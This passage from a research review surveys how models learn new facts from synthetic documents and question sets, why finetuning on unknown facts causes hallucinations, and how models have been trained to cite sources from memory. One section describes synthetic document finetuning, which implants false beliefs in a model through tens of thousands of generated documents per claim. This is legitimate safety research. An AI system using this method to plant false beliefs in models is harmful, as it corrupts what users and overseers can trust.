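A stronger generator does not reliably produce better training text. Kujanpää and colleagues got their best results for the 8- and 14-billion-weight models mostly when each model wrote its own questions and answers, and they attribute the weaker results with larger generators to differences in style. A 3-billion-weight model did better with a larger model's help. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.3 percent in Lin's test after training on its own Active Reading text and 62.3 percent with text from the 70-billion-weight model. Han and colleagues, however, found that the larger generator clearly improved Active Reading documents. The two groups tested different kinds of questions, and neither result shows which generator would be best for bibliographic records.

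### Thousands of documents for one fact

AI safety researchers train models on varied documents to make them treat a false claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe this method, called synthetic document finetuning, in *Believe It or Not*. They start with several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true. A generator proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and ideas for each type, then writes and revises the documents. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

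One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. In tests that included related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, the trained models mostly acted on the implanted claims. They usually kept to these claims even after another model argued against them for four turns. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a different law of gravity, were less stable. Finetuning on varied documents generalized better than finetuning on paraphrases of the original description, which agrees with the results for ordinary facts.

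Newer work uses fewer documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained once on 10,000 documents per fact. At that rate, 100,000 papers would still require a billion documents. References probably need fewer, since a new paper contradicts nothing the model already believes. The goal also differs, because these tests check whether a model's behavior fits one claim, while citing a paper requires reproducing several exact details.

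### Why a few articles fail and many documents work

The studies that found training on articles worked poorly used little text by these standards. Ovadia and colleagues trained on at most ten paraphrases of each passage. The Gemini experiment went through a small set of articles many times, which is closer to repetition than to training on the large synthetic collections. At that size, questions have an advantage because they link the subject directly to the fact. Building such links from documents takes many more tokens, but documents can still present a fact in new contexts after questions have become repetitive.

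Small collections show the start of this process. Abonizio and colleagues trained models on their news articles plus 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 rewritten versions of each. The articles alone helped only modestly, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases. A set of four prompts, three for prose at different reading levels and one for questions, did better than a single paraphrase prompt and came close to retrieval. The questions probably account for most of that gain, because the three prose prompts alone did about as well as simple paraphrasing, though Abonizio and colleagues credit the variety of prompts.

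One study of Japanese news articles seems to contradict the finding that training on questions works well for small collections. In *PASTA*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) generated 200 paraphrases and 50 question-and-answer pairs for each of 128 articles. Training on the questions alone gave 7 percent accuracy on new questions after one round and at most 19 percent in the next four. Training on both paraphrases and questions, with a final stage that taught the model to prefer correct answers over its own, gave 54 percent after one round and up to 82 percent later. The combination also involved more training, and each score rests on only 100 questions. The weak result from questions alone may come from too little training, since Kujanpää's models learned well from questions alone with about 150 per document and several passes.

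A bibliographic record gives a generator fewer facts to write about than a news article does. A generator given only seven fields can combine and reorder them, but it would soon have to repeat itself or invent details about the research. The paper's abstract or full text would supply more true material, as long as every passage also included the title and authors.

A university could afford the computing, even allowing for real processors running several times slower than their theoretical top speed. At that top speed, Han and colleagues estimate that their largest run would take 18.5 hours on one H100, a processor for AI work. If a record has about 200 tokens and needs 440 times as much synthetic text, 100,000 papers would need 8.8 billion tokens, or about 230 hours by the same estimate. Preventing the model from mixing up records may be harder, because accuracy fell in the Gemini experiment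 as the number of facts grew, and in Lin's as the number of articles grew.

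## How training on new facts can cause new errors

Finetuning can teach a model new facts, but it can also make the model give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) traced this effect to training examples with facts the model did not already know.

They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and short questions generated from Wikidata. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they collected one answer made of the likeliest tokens and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, 170 in all. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

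| Category | Rule | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The likeliest answer is always right | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | The likeliest answer is sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers are ever right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

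Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If they stopped training when accuracy on separate questions was highest, usually after 5 to 10 passes, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and these did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and the sets with more unknown facts gave lower accuracy on test questions. The best-fitting formula was

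accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

where K and U are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. Learning the unknown half of a mixed set should therefore cost about 4.2 percentage points, and measured accuracy did fall from 43.0 to 38.8 percent.

With further training, the model began to give wrong answers to questions it had reliably answered correctly before. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6 percent at the early stopping point to 55.8 percent after 50 passes through the training set.

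Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, training it on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. They tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy peaked at 93 percent while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when they left out the unknown facts.

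Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, lost 11 to 12 points of accuracy. Their accuracy on "maybe known" facts fell by 18 to 19 points, so facts that a model recalls unreliably are at greater risk. Many references probably belong in that group.

### Keeping old facts while learning new ones

Kaplan and colleagues compared several remedies on the small model. The table shows the share of unknown facts it learned and its final accuracy on the highly known test facts:

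| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard finetuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Shrinking all weights slightly at each step | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty for moving away from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Larger penalty on weights important for known facts | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
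| Standard finetuning, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation was the only method that taught the new facts and kept most of the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a copy. They then continued training the model on all the facts, adding a penalty whenever its token probabilities moved away from the copy's. Unlike the teacher in Kujanpää's method, this copy does not supply the new facts.

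Training only the attention layers protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. That suits a developer who wants to change only a model's behavior. In the two larger models, however, the researchers got the same protection only by training a single type of matrix within those layers.

The problem looks milder in ordinary instruction training. Kaplan and colleagues finetuned the small model on 15,000 general instructions, some of which contained facts. After standard finetuning, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the highest accuracy reached in any run, compared with 1.7 points below after self-distillation. But standard finetuning lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points from its starting level, and the test had just 229 facts.

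### Two explanations for the errors

One explanation is that new facts disturb stored ones. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. After a million new facts, its accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names and by about 4 points when they had codes.

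They also tested names with some code fragments mixed in. With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixed names, and 10.3 for fully realistic names. The loss was larger when the untrained model's activations for a kind of name were closer to its activations for real cities.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified memory in which a vector k represents each subject and a vector u represents each answer. One training step on a new subject j with answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by

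η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average of the answer vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities, and ⟨ , ⟩ measures how much two vectors point the same way. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also rises for Milan, in proportion to the similarity between Milan and Bergadena. A code has little similarity to Milan, so learning a fact about a code barely changes the scores for Milan. The model loses an old answer when enough of these small changes push a wrong answer's score above that of the old one.

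The other explanation is that the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue that a model has trouble learning the right answers to unfamiliar questions, but can still reduce its training errors by learning what kind of answer such questions usually have. It then gives that kind of answer, a "blind guess", to any unfamiliar question.

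In one study, researchers finetuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, with data chosen so that the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's guesses moved toward an even split between B and C, while on familiar ones it still favored the right answer. In a trivia test, the researchers changed the answers to unfamiliar training questions to "I don't know", and the model declined to answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead gave the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen questions, the model declined about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

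Rewards had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions if it also lost 3 points for declining, but increasingly declined if there was no penalty for doing so. These small tests are direct evidence for OpenAI's argument that scoring rules can teach a model to guess.

#### Evidence that separates them

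The explanations mainly concern different errors. Interference between facts makes a model fail on questions it could once answer, and a habit of guessing makes it invent answers when it never knew the correct ones.

The experiment that trained only the attention layers helps to separate the effect of learning new facts from the effect of practice at guessing. That model trained on all 8,000 unknown questions and their answers but learned almost none of the facts. Kang and colleagues expect a model to learn blind guessing in this situation, yet this one still answered 93.1 percent of the old questions correctly. Practice at guessing therefore does not seem to have damaged the model's knowledge of old facts, whereas learning new ones did. Kaplan and colleagues tested only known facts, so the model may still have become more willing to guess about unknown ones.

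They also treat the difference between names and codes as evidence against the habit explanation. This evidence is weaker, because a model can easily tell a code from a city name, so a habit it learned on codes might not spread to cities.

A LoRA experiment shows that training can make a model decline fewer questions with little loss of knowledge. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, an assistant model, on 21,036 questions. Before training, it declined to answer 3,189 of them. After ten passes over a single new fact, it declined only 758, and just five highly known facts had become unknown. One fact is unlikely to have overwritten thousands of others, so the model had mainly become more likely to answer.

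#### Less attention to the name

Finetuning a model on facts it hasn't learned can make it worse at recalling facts it has. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the birth year, death year, university and major of 2,000 invented people. They then finetuned it on questions about half of these people and tested it on the other half. They repeated the finetuning four times, each time replacing the questions about one of the four details with questions about people the model had never read about. On average, accuracy on the replaced detail fell from 54 to 25 percent, while accuracy on the other three barely changed.

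The models with larger drops also paid less attention to the person's name when they began the answer. Unfamiliar names don't help a model predict the answers, so it may learn to rely on the rest of the question and guess from that even when the name is familiar.

The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. In reasoning tasks, accuracy fell by 16.6 points on questions that used similar words but asked something different, and by 6.7 points on questions that asked the same thing in different words. Kaplan's experiments kept the question's wording fixed and varied the names, so both kinds of similarity probably matter.

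Part of the fall from 54 to 25 percent may come from a lack of recall training rather than from damage. The four altered models were never trained to recall the replaced detail for any known person, and Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments showed that such training can matter a lot. Dang and colleagues found that unknown facts did much less harm when the training data still included some known examples of the same detail.

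### Adding known facts to the training data

Dang and colleagues used this finding in a remedy called KnownPatch, which puts a small set of known facts at the end of training. They tested it on models whose earlier training questions were all about unknown people. When known facts made up the last 20 percent of the data, the models were nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts. Even 5 percent helped substantially. Shuffling the same examples into the rest of the data helped less, so the benefit came partly from putting known facts last.

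The patch also improved recall of details it did not cover. For example, a patch with no birth years still made the model better at giving the birth years of people it had learned about earlier. This suggests that the facts were still in the weights and the model had partly lost the ability to retrieve them. However, Dang and colleagues judged the patch by accuracy on known facts, so it is less clear how many of the newly taught facts the model still remembers afterward.

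Pletenev and colleagues mixed known facts throughout training. They taught their model between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts, either alone, with paraphrases, or with 1 or 10 known facts for each new one. With 3,000 new facts, these were the results:

| Added for each new fact | New facts learned | Score for facts gained | Score for facts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 0.222 | 0.235 |
| 1 paraphrase | 97% | 0.222 | 0.230 |
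| 10 paraphrases | 99% | 0.213 | 0.253 |
| 1 known fact | 92% | 0.229 | 0.202 |
| 10 known facts | 48% | 0.163 | 0.149 |

A fact counted as gained if the model answered questions about it more reliably after training, and as lost if it answered them less reliably. Training on one known fact for each new fact gave the best balance between learning new facts and keeping old ones. Using ten known facts for each new one protected old facts better, but the model then learned fewer than half of the new facts in ten passes. The gains are less impressive than they look, because the test included the 3,000 facts the researchers had taught the model.

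Adding known facts to the training data did not preserve the model's refusals. In almost every version with 10 or more new facts, refusals fell to zero or one, whether or not the data included known facts. This makes sense, since questions with known answers also train the model to answer.

With very small training sets, some models also began to repeat a few answers much more often. After training on ten new facts, one model answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times. Before this training, its most common answer in a comparable count was "Animalia", which it gave 661 times. Adding ten known facts for each new one reduced this repetition, as did using larger training sets.

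### What question-and-answer pairs also teach

Each question-and-answer pair teaches a fact and is also an example of how to respond to a question. A training set made only of these pairs has no examples of declining to answer.

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) measured how much training on new facts changes a model's general behavior. They finetuned three small assistant models on 9,600 questions and short answers from recent biomedical articles or technical documents. On a test of following instructions, the typical response shrank from 190 words to 20. When a user asked for a letter urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence. Scores on four tests that require written answers fell by 35 points on average. Scores barely changed on a multiple-choice test that only compares the probabilities of the options, which suggests that the training changed how the models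 respond more than what they know.

Shi and colleagues largely prevented this by mixing in the models' own earlier answers to general instructions. During training, they kept each model's token probabilities on these answers close to the original ones. The average decline across the five tests shrank from 28.1 to 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts about as well as before. The instructions covered tasks such as mathematics, code and translation, so this result does not show that the method would preserve refusals.

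Whether a model learns to decline depends on which questions it practices answering. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on three versions of a set of example conversations. The base model already knew all the facts in the answers in the first version, half of them in the second, and none in the third. Each version contained 302 refusals. When the researchers then asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained on the first version declined 214 times, the second 13 times, and the third 4 times.

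The model trained on known facts was more accurate when it answered, with 52 percent of its claims supported, compared with 39 to 40 percent for the other two models. But it gave fewer supported facts in total, 2,679 compared with 4,268 for the model trained on the half-known version. Differences in answer length may account for a small part of these results.

Gekhman and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model answered 58.7 percent of test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right, compared with 43.0 percent when it answered everything. Wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22 percent of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 43 to about 36 percent. The model also could not learn the new facts, because the training data no longer contained them.

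A developer who wants a model to learn who wrote certain new papers can't train it to answer "I don't know" to questions about them. The training data would need refusals about other papers, and Kang's control experiment suggests that these must be papers the model can't identify. Without such refusals, training on thousands of questions like "Who wrote 'Roof Temperature and Nest Choice in Urban Swifts'?" could teach a model those papers' authors and also teach it to name authors for any title. The new titles and surnames would resemble ones the model already knows, much as Bergadena resembles real cities, so learning them could also cause errors about papers it already knew.

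## Training models to cite sources from memory

Some researchers have trained models to state a fact and name its source. This is the closest anyone has come to teaching a model references, although the training has covered titles and document codes more than author names.

### Galactica

In *Galactica* (2022), Taylor, Kardas and colleagues described a family of Meta models trained on 106 billion tokens of mostly scientific text, including 48 million papers and abstracts. Wherever a paper cited another work, they inserted that work's title and first author's surname between two special tokens that marked the start and end of the reference. A sentence about recurrent networks, for example, contained "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter" between these tokens. To get a reference from the trained model, a user ended a passage with the start token, and the model continued with a title.

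Each citation therefore gave the model practice in going from a statement about a work to its title. Taylor and colleagues tested this in three ways. In two tests, the model had to name the paper that introduced a concept, such as the image-recognition method ResNet. In the third, it had to supply the reference at a point where a real arXiv paper cited something. These are the shares of correct references:

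| | Machine learning concepts | Other scientific concepts | Passages from papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 125 million weights | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| Galactica, 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Keyword search | 30.9% | 17.3% | 5.3% |
| Search by meaning, finetuned | 27.6% | 11.8% | 8.2% |

The largest model easily beat both search systems, but a later test had the opposite result. In *Benchmark for Evaluation and Analysis of Citation Recommendation Models* (2024), the version of Galactica with 6.7 billion weights had the right paper among its top ten suggestions at most 4 percent of the time in any field, compared with 11 to 20 percent for keyword search. For papers with no citations, the rates were 0.3 percent for Galactica and 38 percent for keyword search. The choice of papers probably explains part of the disagreement,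 since a search index can hold an uncited paper as easily as a famous one.

Taylor and colleagues also found that Galactica favored much-cited papers. They counted how often each reference appeared in the training text, and compared the true references with the model's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

D = max |F_true(k) − F_model(k)|

Here F(k) is the share of references that go to works with at most k mentions, and D is the largest gap at any k between F(k) for the true references and F(k) for the model's. If 30 percent of the true references but only 10 percent of the model's went to works with at most 20 mentions, D would be at least 0.2. D shrank as the models grew, but the largest model's references still went to popular papers more often than the true ones did.

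#### Titles or codes

In a separate experiment, Taylor and colleagues trained two models with 6.7 billion weights each, one using paper titles as identifiers and the other using codes of letters and digits. They asked both models for the papers behind 1,705 machine learning methods. The table groups the results by how often the training text cited each paper. "Wrong" means the model named a real paper other than the right one.

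| Mentions | Titles: correct | Titles: invented | Titles: wrong | Codes: correct | Codes: invented | Codes: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 54.5% | 31.7% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 94.7% |
| 5–9 | 36.3% | 29.5% | 34.2% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| 25–49 | 53.4% | 8.7% | 37.9% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 56.3% |
| 100–499 | 64.6% | 8.3% | 27.1% | 63.5% | 1.0% | 35.4% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% |

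When the model cited papers by title, it almost never invented references for papers with many mentions, but more than a fifth of its references to the most-cited papers still went to the wrong work. Citing by code nearly eliminated invention even for rarely mentioned papers, but only because the model gave another paper's code instead. References to the wrong paper are arguably worse for readers than invented ones because they are harder to detect.

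In this test, titles had their largest advantage for papers with fewer than ten mentions. A model can partly guess a title from the name of a method, whereas it has to memorize a code.

Meta took Galactica's public demo offline within days of its release in November 2022, after scientists complained that it wrote convincing but false text.

### A code for every document

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to cite any document it had trained on, not only scientific papers. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people, using the same kind of biographies as Allen-Zhu and Li. Each document mixed facts about two to four people, and each fact appeared in only one document. The document's identifier combined the first three letters of each person's surname, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh" for Brown,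 Goodwin, Austin and Johnston.

They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, in two stages. It first read all the documents with their identifiers. It then practiced on questions about half of the documents, and training raised

P(answer | question) × P(identifier | question, answer)

so the model learned to answer first and then name the source. Khalifa and colleagues tested it on the other half of the documents, for which it had practiced no questions. Success depended on where the identifier had appeared in the first stage:

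| Position of the identifier | Citing documents without practice questions |
|---|---|
| Before the document | Poor, and answers also became less accurate |
| After the document | Poor |
| After every sentence | Worked, but added about 80 percent more training tokens |
| After the document, with the model reciting the rest of the text before it cites | Worked, but made answers longer |

When the identifier appeared only at the end of a document, the model learned to predict it from the whole document, but a question contains only one fact from that document. Allen-Zhu and Li's model had failed for a similar reason when it was trained on only one version of each biography.

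With a surname code as the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8 percent of questions correctly and gave the right source for 47.3 percent of those correct answers. With random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, it answered 95.9 percent correctly and gave the right source for 39.8 percent of those. The model therefore got both the answer and the source right for about 42 percent of questions with surname codes and 38 percent with random numbers.

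The result for random numbers is better evidence that the model linked facts to sources, because a code based on a surname gives the model a hint. Khalifa and colleagues print the model's top three suggestions for each of two questions about people named West, and five of the six contain "wes". But they also show that the model used more than the surname, since its suggestions for different people with the same surname rarely overlapped.

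The model learned to cite sources only when the training data included several copies of each document with the sentences shuffled. Copying facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations. That comparison may be unfair, because a copied fact appears in several documents, and the model may have cited one other than the document scored as correct.

### Titles learned from questions

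Real documents are longer and less regular than lists of invented facts. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, built a benchmark from about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, arXiv papers and fictional documents that no model could have been trained on before. They used each document's title as its identifier and compared two ways of teaching models these identifiers.

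Passive indexing adds the title after each passage of the document. Active indexing also trains the model on generated questions and answers, in two directions:

- From source to fact, the question names the document. For the invented paper on swifts, it might ask what "Roof Temperature and Nest Choice in Urban Swifts" found about roofs.
- From fact to source, the question names no document, and the answer gives a title after each claim. Answering it requires information from two or more documents, such as several papers on where birds nest.

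Training in both directions is a natural precaution against the reversal curse. All the models then practiced answering questions with citations. The table shows the share of correct citations for Qwen2.5-7B. For Wikipedia and web pages, a citation counted as correct if the cited document supported the claim. For arXiv papers and fictional documents, it had to name the document the question came from.

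| Training before the practice questions | Wikipedia | Web pages | arXiv papers | Fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Title after each passage | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Title after each fact | 20.5% | 11.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Source to fact | 26.7% | 18.6% | 23.6% | 12.6% |
| Fact to source | 31.4% | 28.0% | 30.8% | 21.6% |
| Both directions | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

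Placing the title after each fact had worked on Khalifa's documents but achieved almost nothing on arXiv papers. Training from fact to source was better than the reverse on all four collections, as expected, because the test also goes from fact to source. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, training from source to fact gave only 3.0 percent on arXiv papers, compared with 17.6 percent for fact to source. The benefit of combining the two directions is less certain because the combined training set had about twice as much generated text.

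Wikipedia is a special case because its articles are usually named after their subjects, so a model can often guess the source from the question.

Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 for citations, and it got 23.0 percent right for Wikipedia and none for web pages or arXiv papers. But they could restrict only their own models to the list of valid titles, and a language model had written some of the web pages' titles. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about how well GPT-4.1 remembers references.

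#### Larger models and more text

After active indexing, larger Qwen2.5 models cited more accurately on all four collections. For arXiv papers, accuracy was 20.0 percent with 3 billion weights, 32.6 percent with 7 billion and 34.8 percent with 14 billion. After passive indexing, larger models were more accurate for Wikipedia and slightly more accurate for web pages, but even the largest reached only 2.3 percent for arXiv papers.

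Accuracy also rose with the amount of generated text, and in experiments with only the fictional documents, it was still rising when that text reached 16 times the length of the originals. Repeating the originals did not help. Variety alone was not enough either, since notes in the style of Yang and colleagues' EntiGraph, with titles appended, did worse than active indexing.

Repetition improved the model's memory of the titles without making them more useful. The table shows how often a model trained on the fictional documents put the right title first:

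| Training | Given the whole document | Given a question and the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Titles appended | 27.0% | 7.8% |
| Titles appended, more repetitions | 74.6% | 6.0% |
| Active indexing | 95.2% | 54.2% |

Models trained with active indexing seem to have used more than clues in the titles. About 40 percent of their citations were correct even when many other titles resembled the question and answer more closely than the right one did, compared with 55.9 percent when the right title was an obvious match.

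The method may work less well as the number of documents grows. The 7-billion-weight model cited the fictional documents correctly 46.7 percent of the time when trained on them alone, but 24.4 percent when trained on the full collection. The smaller experiments also allowed more generated text per document, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of collection size. They are consistent with the declines Lin and colleagues saw when they added more Wikipedia articles.

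#### Side effects and mistakes

Training a model to cite did not always teach it more facts. For arXiv papers, active indexing raised citation accuracy by 30 percentage points over passive indexing, while the average rating of the answers rose only from 65.7 to 66.6 out of 100. The model may already have known much of the science but not which papers it came from.

Training on the fictional documents with titles reduced accuracy on general trivia questions from 56.0 to 50.5 percent. Training on the same documents without titles reduced it to 50.8 percent, so most of the loss came from the narrow training material.

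Some of the wrong citations were to documents that had relevant titles but didn't contain the answer. For example, one model was asked how Boston was addressing unequal access to technology. It cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", but the answer was in a document about Boston's infrastructure.

A good search system still outperformed memory. On the fictional documents, a model using memory alone answered 31.9 percent of questions correctly, compared with 62.2 percent with a good search system and 19.8 percent with a poor one. Combining memory with the poor search system yielded 36.1 percent, so memory of sources may be most useful as a backup.

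### Authors and the rest of the record

Galactica learned one surname for each work, Khalifa's model learned codes, and Huang's models learned titles. None of them had to produce a volume and page range or a full author list, which was the least accurate field in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

*CiteBART* (2024) comes closer to testing names. It describes a model that fills in a hidden author-date citation, such as "(Chitturi et al., 2007)", from the surrounding text. The model invented some citations, including one with a single letter as the first author's name. But these citations usually contain only one or two surnames and a year.

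No study from 2026 seems to have trained a model on authors and titles in several formats and then counted the references it invented. Most research on citation relies on retrieval instead. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, counts 73 studies that attribute text to sources after retrieving them, and three that change a model's design or training so that it can attribute text from memory. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also uses retrieval, training a 4-billion-parameter model to use search tools to find the paper that a passage cites.

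Author lists would probably be harder to learn than titles. In a preliminary test by Huang and colleagues, a Llama model with 1 billion weights read a paper and had to pick out its title or number. After training, it chose the right title 53.3 percent of the time but the right number only 2.0 percent of the time, even though the numbers reflected the papers' topics. A title summarizes its paper, while surnames, like numbers, contain little information about its contents. Khalifa's results with random numbers suggest that a model can still learn arbitrary links like these, at least for short documents that it reads many times.

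Khalifa's and Huang's models also could not invent an identifier, because software made them choose from a list of real ones. Only Taylor's comparison of titles and codes measured how often a trained model invents a source. A developer could use a list of real papers in a finished product and store each paper's title, authors, year and pages in it. A program could then print the full record, much as Rao and Callison-Burch's tool fetches one from a database. The model would need to remember only which paper to cite, but if it chose the wrong one, the reader would get a complete and accurate reference to the wrong work.
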